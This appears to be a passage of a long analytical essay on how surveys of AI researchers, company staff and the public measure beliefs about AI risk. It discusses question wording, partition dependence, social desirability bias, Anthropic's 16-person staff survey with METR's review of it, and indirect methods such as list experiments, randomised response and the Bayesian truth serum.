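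Researchers also don't seem to lower their estimates as they think more about the subject. AI Impacts argues that if reminders of other rare events reliably reduced people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have come across such reminders and lowered theirs. But their median for extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. People may think about AI's impact because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues note about a related result, so the comparison doesn't show how thinking changes a given person's estimate.

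The paper also contains a more dramatic version of this comparison that is probably wrong. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, but if 71% of the same group had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

Other evidence suggests that experts can still give low answers when asked for percentages. In the institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less. But those experts had months to think and debate, while the typical respondent to AI Impacts' survey spent about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire.

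AI Impacts is right that one experiment on the public doesn't overturn the researchers' 5%, but its replies are arguments about what researchers probably mean. Giving the examples to half of the next sample would answer the question directly. The survey could also show each answer in both forms, such as "5%, or 1 in 20", and let respondents revise it.

### The pull of an equal split

The five-outcome question may also bias answers, because people who divide 100% among a list of outcomes tend to give each a similar share. This is called partition dependence, since the probability people give an event depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. In 2005, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. They found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis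 showed it.

With five outcomes, an equal split gives 20% to "extremely bad". Suppose that a respondent puts weight *w* on the equal split and the rest on what she believes:

stated probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

If she writes 5%, her belief depends on *w* as follows:

| Weight on the equal split | Belief behind a stated 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 25% | 0% |

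The weight can't be more than 25% for anyone who answers 5%, but even a modest weight would make a large proportional difference to a small probability.

The survey gives mixed evidence that respondents tended to split the total evenly across the five outcomes. The median for a "more or less neutral" outcome was 20% in all seven groups that Grace and colleagues compare, including academics, people in industry and graduates from different regions. An even split would produce that figure, but 20% is also a round number that a researcher with no strong view might choose. However, 36% of respondents gave 0% to at least one of the two extreme outcomes, so they did not split the total evenly. When a different team asked AI researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, well below an equal share.

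A question about a single event also implies a partition, between the event happening and not happening. An equal split then gives 50%, so partition dependence should raise answers to the extinction questions more than answers to the five-outcome question. Consistent with this, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general extinction question, compared with 38% for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question. The opposite order would be more logical, because "extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction and respondents to the five-outcome question were told to assume that very capable machines will exist. But the extinction questions always came later, so respondents may also have changed their minds.

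A split ballot could measure the effect by dividing "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes" for half the sample. An equal split across the resulting six outcomes would give these two a combined 33%, compared with 20% for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome version. If that half gave the two a higher total than the other half gave "extremely bad", dividing the category would be raising the answers. The six-outcome version would also show how much of the risk researchers attribute to extinction.

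### What researchers name when nobody suggests an answer

A survey can ask about risk without listing options or requesting a percentage. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, and 3.4% mentioned existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers |
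|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The share depends on which answers are counted. Answers about losing control of AI may have gone into "alignment and control", and AI Impacts' extinction questions explicitly include disempowerment. Adding these two categories brings the total to at most 8.4%. It could be lower, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories and some worries about alignment have nothing to do with catastrophe.

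The 3.4% also looks less small when compared with the other figures. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, and the most common one covered barely a tenth of them. Misinformation accounted for only 8.8% of answers, yet disinformation was among the three most common choices when the same researchers selected harms from a list. When each respondent names only one worry, open questions produce low percentages for almost everything.

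An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a probability question measures how likely the respondent thinks an event is. In a single sample, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment on the general question, but the AI scenario that the largest share of respondents (86%) thought deserved substantial or extreme concern was the spread of false information. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in a chart of eleven scenarios.

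People seldom worry in proportion to expected deaths, and they think more easily of a harm they already see in their work than of a distant one they can't picture. Researchers could therefore truly believe in a 5% chance of extinction without naming it first, even though 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths and few other worries about AI come close. The low share in the London survey is some evidence that researchers' everyday concerns aren't based on the 5%, but not that they would give a lower number if asked.

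O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions in principle. They argue that asking researchers to forecast treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The last point is fair, since a respondent who is worried about privacy cannot express that when asked for the probability of extinction.

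The team also infers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but its own results only partly support this. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Even if 10% of respondents would agree with anything, true agreement would still be about 46%. Among researchers who thought it inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Most people who expected very capable AI still named something else, so how capable they expect AI to become can't be inferred from their answers to the open question.

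### Does the question create the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

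Respondents who think such machines are impossible can still answer a question that begins with "assume", but their answer is about a world they don't expect. If a researcher sees a 50% chance that the machines will ever exist and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, her overall estimate of the risk from them is 5%, and quoting the 10% without the assumption doubles it.

However, only the five-outcome question contains this assumption. The three extinction questions simply ask about future AI, and their medians were no lower, so the assumption can't explain the 5% unless it still influenced respondents when they reached the later question.

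Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The objection has merit because two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of different disasters. But it isn't clear that more detail would lower the estimates, since the one version of the question that names a cause, losing control of AI, had the highest median. Even that version's phrase, "inability to control," doesn't explain how extinction would happen, and a step-by-step scenario might seem less likely to some respondents and more vivid to others.

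Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it's important to find out whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts adds that people have often assumed nobody working in AI is worried about it, and even rough guesses can disprove that. Governments also make implicit guesses about the future whenever they decide to speed up or regulate a technology.

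This defence justifies asking the question, but supports only modest use of the answers. The survey shows that many researchers don't dismiss the risk when asked about it. Dietterich also complains that most respondents don't analyse the risk carefully and don't have to back up their predictions. Grace's reply doesn't really answer this, and AI Impacts itself advises treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful work.

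Anyone could test part of Dietterich's objection with the anonymised responses to the 2023 survey, which are public. A random half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. If the survey's focus on extinction inflates the answers, this half might have given lower probabilities than the other half.

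## Do experts, executives and officials give the answers expected of them?

Some probably give the answers expected of them, but nobody appears to have measured social desirability bias in AI experts directly. Its size is therefore unknown, and it is unclear whether it makes their estimates of risk too high or too low. The most consequential case so far involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In February 2026 it judged, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that a new model could not replace its junior researchers. Five of the 16 did not give the reassuring answer at first, and the company then asked those five what they had meant.

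### Appearance, self-image and strategy

Impression management means adjusting an answer to look good to others. An executive does this if she privately fears a catastrophe but ticks "low risk" on a form her board will read. Impression management should therefore weaken when nobody can link an answer to the respondent.

People can overrate themselves even when no one else will see their answers. If a manager sincerely but wrongly believes that his team's safeguards are excellent, making the survey anonymous can't correct his answer, because he is already reporting what he believes.

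People can be honestly wrong by a wide margin about how much AI helps them with their own work. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but thought afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect. In a later METR survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but an early look at public outputs suggested that the highest estimates were overstated.

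METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had its past findings in mind, which would make them better judges than most. But they also work for an organisation known for those findings, where colleagues would expect a modest estimate.

A strategic answer is meant to influence a decision, whether or not the respondent cares what others think of him. A researcher who wants stricter regulation might put a risk at 30% when he believes it is 10%, and an official who wants to avoid new duties might understate it. Anonymity may make this easier, since nobody can ask the respondent to defend his number. Reporting medians limits the effect of such answers. If one of 16 respondents raises an answer from 10% to 90%, the mean rises by five percentage points, but the median moves little or not at all as long as the other answers are close together.

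### Expected by whom?

Nearly everyone agrees that it looks better to have voted, so researchers can predict which way people will misreport whether they voted. There is no such agreement about which estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe looks best. An estimate of 20% may sound hysterical in a university department where most people regard extinction as science fiction, and complacent among people who put the risk at 70%.

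One participant in a 2020 survey of researchers who work on AI alignment and long-term strategy wrote in a forum comment that it felt odd to give 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. The commenter also worried about making the whole community look weird, but gave their true estimates anyway. After conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities of advanced AI arriving soon, however, the commenter noticed having unintentionally given unusually low ones. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that people can adjust their answers to suit an audience without intending to.

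Employees of a single company can also face conflicting pressures. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now publicly traded and worth about $1 trillion. An employee who gives a high estimate of the risk is repeating the company's founding concern, but she is also saying something awkward about a product whose success affects the share price. Which pressure matters more probably depends on whether she expects a colleague, a regulator or an investor to read her answer.

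If people shift their answers towards the view of their own circle, the bias won't cancel out across circles. Suppose that everyone in two groups of equal size believes the risk is 10%, but the respectable answer is 2% in one group and 30% in the other. If everyone shifts their answer halfway towards the respectable one, the groups report 6% and 20%. A survey would show a 14-point gap between groups that actually agree, and an average of 13% instead of 10%.

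### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's staff survey concerned the danger that AI could automate research and development and make progress too fast for society to manage. The company uses AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Its older tests had become too easy to settle the matter. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, scored 0.613 on an automated evaluation where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on the staff survey to judge the model's capability, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

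The survey asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The sample deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as researchers. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the probability was above 50%, the threshold it used. They thought the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself or weigh priorities as someone who knew the organisation would.

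That was the result after follow-up. At first, 11 people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a document describing its tests. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it was inaccurate to count the missing answer as a no, and proposed reporting that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

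Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a result even if nobody feels any pressure. In a hypothetical version of the survey, four of the 16 people believe the model will meet the threshold and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is therefore six, made up of three believers and three non-believers who misread the question. Following up with those six removes the three mistakes and lowers the count to three. The true number is four, but nobody contacts the believer who answered "unlikely" by mistake. Checking all 16 answers would have given the correct count.

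The follow-up also shows that the survey wasn't anonymous, at least to whoever sent the messages. METR notes that employees may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. It found no reason to think that employees faced strong pressure here, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

Staff could see what was at stake, because the questionnaire's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that tier "out or in". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this wording nudged people towards understating the model's capabilities. An employee could have done so to please a manager, or strategically, to spare the company a burden.

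In its system card, Anthropic (2026) explains that crossing the threshold required two safeguards: a level of security that the model already had and a written case that the company had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The company was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it had already prepared a report on the risk of sabotage. Staff who knew that these preparations reduced the burden of crossing the threshold had less reason to answer strategically.

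Respondents' other answers don't seem intended to make the model look weak. The median respondent estimated that it had raised their productivity by 100%, with estimates ranging from 30% to 700%. However, only the replacement question was tied to the threshold, so someone proud of the product could have given a high productivity estimate and still answered that question cautiously.

Ambiguous wording may explain more of the changed answers than pressure does. In the system card, Anthropic writes that none of the 16 thought the model could fully automate an entry-level role with current or near-future scaffolding, but also that some thought it already could with "sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". Both claims can be true only if "sufficiently powerful" means more powerful than anything the company could expect to have soon. The survey specified "modest" improvements, a word the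 risk report left out. An employee who had seen an experimental setup double the model's score on one test could reasonably have wondered what counted as modest.

METR classed the leading wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues, and was more concerned about the answer options. Someone who put the chance of the model replacing a junior researcher at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 frank answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge AI's effects on their work, especially the limits of a model they have hardly used. It advised using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either offering an option such as "<1%" or letting staff enter any percentage.

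METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but allowed it to appear without redactions.

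METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the report would be corrected to state that one person never directly answered and to include the missing word "modest". By August, Anthropic had issued another risk report, which used a scored test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but hadn't. A scored test removes the temptation to please a manager, but the company still chooses the pass mark and decides what to do when a model exceeds it. In February a model exceeded a pass mark, and the staff survey supported the judgement that this didn't matter.

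### Ninety-one per cent against thirty-nine

A much larger survey of Anthropic's staff found them far more optimistic about AI's abilities than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

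The gap alone doesn't show that employees of an AI company are repeating their employer's position. The two groups may hold different beliefs, and differences between the two surveys may also have affected the answers.

The staff and public surveys used different procedures. According to a Korean-language summary, 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff answered an internal poll in August, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". Even if 21% of the public chose "don't know" on the Nobel question and all of them would have said yes if pressed, the public figure would rise only to about 52%.

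Desirability bias would have to be very large to account for the rest. If only 39% of the staff really expected such discoveries, 85% of the doubters (52 of every 61) would have had to give an answer they didn't believe. If only 20% of doubters went along with the expected answer, the true figure would be about 89%.

The two groups also have good reasons to hold different beliefs. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and they see more of the technology once they do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic staff who use AI at work, but only 26% of US adults who do, say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. These self-estimates have the weakness that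 METR's trial exposed, but a difference in experience this large could easily change people's forecasts.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. If staff had simply wanted to praise their product, they would presumably have praised its current abilities too, although colleagues can check claims about the present more easily than claims about 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more job losses, and the link was about equally strong. Neither result rules out bias. Even if the two groups' percentages had matched, both could be wrong, because staff might have exaggerated to please their employer and the public might have exaggerated equally because of news coverage. The same caution applies to the GovAI survey, in which AI company staff agreed more with the safety practices.

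### Before and after a talk

Changes in the same people's answers are more informative, because each person's earlier answer serves as a comparison. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience answered the same questions about extinction before and after hearing Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure his own effect on the audience.

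Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

Soares and Kestin acknowledge that people who had just heard such a talk may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. Answering anonymously on their own devices should have reduced that pressure. But the audience could easily tell which answer the speaker hoped for, and some may have wanted to show, if only to themselves, that they had listened.

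| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Persuasion would produce this pattern, since people who already know the arguments learn less from hearing them again. Social pressure would too, because newcomers have less settled views and more reason to defer to the speaker. The expert row covers only two people, so it adds little evidence. Participants also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when the talk may have changed their idea of how much there was to know.

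*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and interprets this as further evidence that they really changed their minds. This is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who wants to seem persuaded has the same motive to seem sure. Asking the audience again a few weeks later, in a survey with no visible connection to the event, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the increase persisted, pressure in the room could not be the main cause. If it disappeared, people might have been polite the first time or might have forgotten the arguments.

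### What anonymity changes

In other fields, researchers can sometimes check sensitive answers against records. In a 2008 study, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau randomly assigned University of Maryland graduates to a telephone interview, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, then compared their answers with university records. Graduates admitted embarrassing facts more often, and answered more accurately, on the web than to an interviewer. Most surveys of AI researchers are online and so avoid this problem, but surveys in which an interviewer questions an executive or official are still exposed to it.

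Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues published three experiments with college students in 2012, in which complete anonymity sometimes led people to admit more undesirable things but consistently made their reports less accurate. People seem to take less care over answers they can't be held to. So neither more embarrassing answers nor a higher average risk estimate in an anonymous survey proves that respondents were more honest. Anthropic's follow-ups had a legitimate purpose, because researchers can't ask an anonymous respondent whether she misread the question.

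Evidence on officials is thinner. A chapter of the World Bank's *Government Analytics Handbook* (2023) describes an experiment in which public servants in Romania answered questions about their work either online or face to face. The method made little difference to national averages but did affect results for individual organisations. Changing the method might therefore distort a ranking of agencies even if it barely changed the results for the civil service as a whole. The questions covered topics such as motivation and management, and officials may find it harder to admit that nobody at their agency knows how to shut down a recently deployed AI system than to answer these.

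## Can indirect questions and incentives recover franker answers?

Indirect questions have recovered franker answers in some surveys, but they need far more respondents than most surveys of AI experts and officials have. They hide each person's answer even from the researcher, who can still estimate how many people hold a view. Another approach, the Bayesian truth serum, scores answers so that honest ones earn more on average. It led psychologists to admit to more bad research practices, though the survey had no records to check the extra admissions against.

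### Three ways to hide an answer

Suppose a survey wants to know how many employees of AI companies accept the statement "my company is taking unacceptable risks". In a list experiment, a random half of them see a list of harmless statements, such as "I use AI tools every day". The other half see the same list plus the statement about risks. Everyone reports only how many statements they accept, and the estimate is:

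share who accept the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it

If people accept an average of 2.4 statements on the longer list and 2.1 on the shorter one, the estimate is that 30% accept the extra statement. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others. It also fails to protect anyone who accepts every statement on the longer list, because her count reveals that she accepted the extra one. Designers can make this rarer by including a pair of harmless statements that few people would accept together. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, listed paying union dues alongside giving money to the Tea Party.

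In randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance decides which question a person answers. Each respondent privately draws a card, which carries the sensitive statement with probability *p* and its opposite otherwise. She says "true" or "false" without showing the card. If *t* is the share of people who accept the sensitive statement and *y* is the share who say "true", then:

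y = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t)

t = (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If *p* is 0.7 and 42% of respondents say "true", *t* is 0.12 / 0.4, or 30%. In a simpler variant, respondents toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer honestly if it lands tails.

The crosswise model pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one of known frequency, such as "my mother was born in October, November or December", so it needs no cards or coins. Respondents choose between two answers, "both or neither is true" and "exactly one is true". Warner's formula still applies, with *y* as the share who choose "both or neither" and *p* as the frequency of the harmless statement. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) gives an example in which *y* is 65% and *p* is 25%, so *t*, the estimated share for whom the sensitive statement is true, is (0.65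 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 20%.

In both designs, a single answer gives some evidence of what a respondent thinks but doesn't prove it. In the card example, answering "true" raises the probability that the respondent accepts the sensitive statement from 30% to 50%, and answering "false" lowers it to about 16%. An employee who understands this may still hesitate to answer frankly if her employer can see her answer.

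### What the privacy costs

Hiding answers adds noise to the estimate. With 50 respondents, a true share of 30% and a standard deviation of 1 in the list counts, the standard errors are:

direct question: √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.06

randomised response: √(0.42 × 0.58 / 50) / 0.4 = 0.17

list experiment: √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.28

| Method | Standard error with 50 respondents | Respondents needed for a standard error of 5 points |
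|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6 points | about 85 |
| Crosswise model (p = 0.25) | 14 points | about 385 |
| Randomised response (p = 0.7) | 17 points | about 610 |
| List experiment | 28 points | about 1,600 |

A list experiment with 50 people that gave an estimate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval from −25% to 85%. With 16 people, the number in Anthropic's staff survey, the standard error would be 50 percentage points.

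A biased direct question can therefore get closer to the truth than an unbiased list experiment. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated how large the bias must be for the list experiment to be the better choice. With 1,000 respondents, it must exceed 5.6 points, as corrected in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The same formula gives about 25 points for 50 respondents, so in a survey the size of GovAI's, a list experiment would be worthwhile only if misreporting biased the direct answers by roughly that much or more.

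Large surveys could use a list experiment. If all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had taken part in one, the standard error would have been between 3 and 4 percentage points, so the survey could have reliably detected only a bias of about 10 points or more. The sensitive item would have had to be a yes-or-no statement, such as "I think the chance of human extinction from AI is at least 10%", because none of the three techniques works directly with a free numerical answer.

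Better designs reduce the loss of precision. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two different lists, and the sensitive statement appears in one of them, chosen at random. Blair and colleagues report that this halves the variance, which would lower the standard error for 50 people from 28 points to 20. In randomised response, raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the standard error from 17 points to 8. But there would then be a 79% chance that a respondent who answered "true" accepts the sensitive statement, so the method would largely fail to hide individual answers.

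### A vote in Mississippi

Researchers can test these techniques on questions whose correct answer is known. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it, but 57.6% of voters rejected it. Rosenfeld and colleagues later surveyed people who had voted, according to public records, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In those counties, 65.3% of voters had voted "no".

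When interviewers asked directly, only 30% of respondents said that they had voted "no". Many refused to answer or said they didn't know, but even among people who reported a vote, the figure was just 40%. The list experiment put the "no" vote at 43.8%, with a confidence interval from 31% to 57%. Randomised response came much closer to the actual result. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes", and the coin should have accounted for 50 points of that. The other 18.5 points came from the half who answered honestly, so about 37% had voted "yes" and 63% "no".

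When the interviewers asked how an earlier practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, so some people had probably not tossed a coin or had lied about the result. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated their estimate assuming that some respondents hadn't tossed a coin, and got 54.9%, which is still much closer to the actual vote than the direct answers were. The list experiment failed a statistical check of its assumptions, which may explain some of its poor performance.

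### Honest people who seem to confess

A method can produce a realistic total while misclassifying individuals. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested for this with dice games among 6,152 online workers in the United States. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and could claim a $2 bonus if they were right. Only one in six should have won, so the researchers could tell from the number of claims that about 25% of players had cheated. They then asked players, either directly or with an indirect technique, whether they had played honestly.

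Only 10% of the cheats admitted cheating when asked directly, compared with almost 30% under the crosswise model. But the crosswise model also classed 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. In a second game, where the computer could record the roll, only about 5% of players cheated. Direct questions estimated the share of cheats accurately, while the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 points. Two versions of randomised response produced few false admissions but were no better than direct questions at identifying cheats.

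Researchers had favoured the crosswise model in earlier studies because it produced higher estimates of bad behaviour than direct questions did. Höglinger and Jann call this the "more-is-better" assumption. It is even riskier in surveys about AI, because nobody knows whether experts overstate or understate the danger to look good, so a higher estimate from an indirect question would not show that the answers were more honest. If academics understate their fears and safety researchers exaggerate theirs, the two biases could cancel, and a list experiment might match the direct answers even though both groups were misreporting. Analysing each group separately would reveal this, but Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 respondents can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points between groups.

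People who answer at random could explain most of the false admissions. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that 12% to 30% of respondents do this in crosswise surveys, perhaps because the instructions confuse them. If *r* is their share, the survey will on average report:

estimate = (1 − r) × true share + r × 50%

With *r* at 20%, a true share of 5% is estimated as 14%, close to what happened in the second dice game. The error is largest for rare behaviour. If 2% of a company's employees had concealed a safety problem, the survey estimate would be about 12%.

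Atsusaka and Stevenson propose adding a second crosswise question about something that practically nobody has done, such as bribing someone to move up the waiting list for an organ transplant. If the estimate for this question is 10%, about 20% of people are answering at random, and the analyst can remove their effect from the estimate for the main question. The correction worked in simulations. It assumes that people pay equal attention to both questions, and it makes the estimate noisier, so it suits large surveys better.

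Some evidence is more favourable to the crosswise model. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive behaviour in road traffic and instructed some of them to make a good impression. The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but not the crosswise estimates. This suggests the technique resists deliberate faking, but it does not rule out false admissions, because people who answer at random will do so whatever impression they want to make.

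### Thirty years of list experiments

Whether it is worth hiding people's answers also depends on how much they usually misreport. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases where researchers had expected misreporting. On average, direct questions overstated support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8 points. For racial prejudice, religious prejudice and prejudice against gay people, the average differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

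The review measures disagreement between two methods because the true answers are usually unknown. It also found that 98 of the 264 list experiments were so small that direct questions would probably have been more accurate.

Blair and colleagues argue that misreporting on sensitive questions requires four conditions. The respondent must have a person or organisation in mind, think that this party could learn or infer the answer, think that it prefers a particular answer, and expect negative consequences for giving a different one. An AI company employee answering a survey from her own managers could easily meet all four. A professor answering an anonymous survey from another university may not think that anyone could learn or infer her answer, or may not expect negative consequences from it, so hiding it further with an indirect question would add noise for little benefit.

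Like anonymity, indirect questions can't correct the answers of people who sincerely overrate their own work.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose each option. They earn more if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that 50% of people give is "surprisingly common" if they predicted 25%, but surprisingly uncommon if they predicted 75%. The total score is:

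score = ln(actual share / average predicted share) + reward for an accurate prediction

The average here is a geometric mean, which analysts calculate by averaging the logarithms.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose the staff of an AI company all think that either 20% or 40% of them are privately worried about its safety, and that the two are equally likely. An employee who is worried herself should then think 40% is twice as likely as 20%, so she predicts that 33% are worried. By the same reasoning, an employee who isn't worried predicts 29%. If everyone is honest, the first part of the score will be:

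| | Score for "worried" | Score for "not worried" |
|---|---|---|
| If 40% are worried | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| If 20% are worried | −0.39 | 0.13 |

The worried employee thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the top row is right, so she expects:

honest answer: 2/3 × 0.27 − 1/3 × 0.39 = 0.05

dishonest answer: −2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.13 = −0.06

A worried employee has a higher expected score if she answers honestly, even though she knows she is in the minority. An employee who isn't worried also does better by saying so, with an expected score of 0.01 instead of −0.10.

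This depends on the other employees also being honest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) explains that the proof also needs a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how common each opinion is. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites an example in which the method fails with three respondents. It also reports Prelec's warning that the advantage of honesty shrinks when people already know how common each opinion is or give the same answer for different reasons.

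Both problems are likely in AI surveys. Many researchers have seen the published results of earlier surveys, and the language researchers who rejected the statement about an AI catastrophe did so for several reasons. The method also works only with categories, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). A survey would therefore have to replace open-ended estimates of the probability of extinction with bands such as "5–10%".

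The reward also has to outweigh the respondent's reason for lying. A small payment might persuade someone who is mildly embarrassed, but probably not an executive whose answer could affect a regulation or a share price.

### Brands that don't exist and research that misleads

In experiments reported in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec made people more honest about small matters by paying them according to how their answers scored. Participants said which brands and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones.

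The record is weaker for questions about what people would pay for something, which they tend to overstate. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review, describes a comparison in which the truth serum removed this bias for only one of the goods tested. Making people believe their answers would have real consequences worked better, producing answers statistically indistinguishable from real choices.

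The best-known use of truth-telling incentives with professionals is a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, found that the incentives increased admissions, especially of practices that respondents considered harder to defend. We would expect this pattern if shame had been holding people back. But we still have to assume that more admissions mean more truthful answers, because no records existed to show who had done what.

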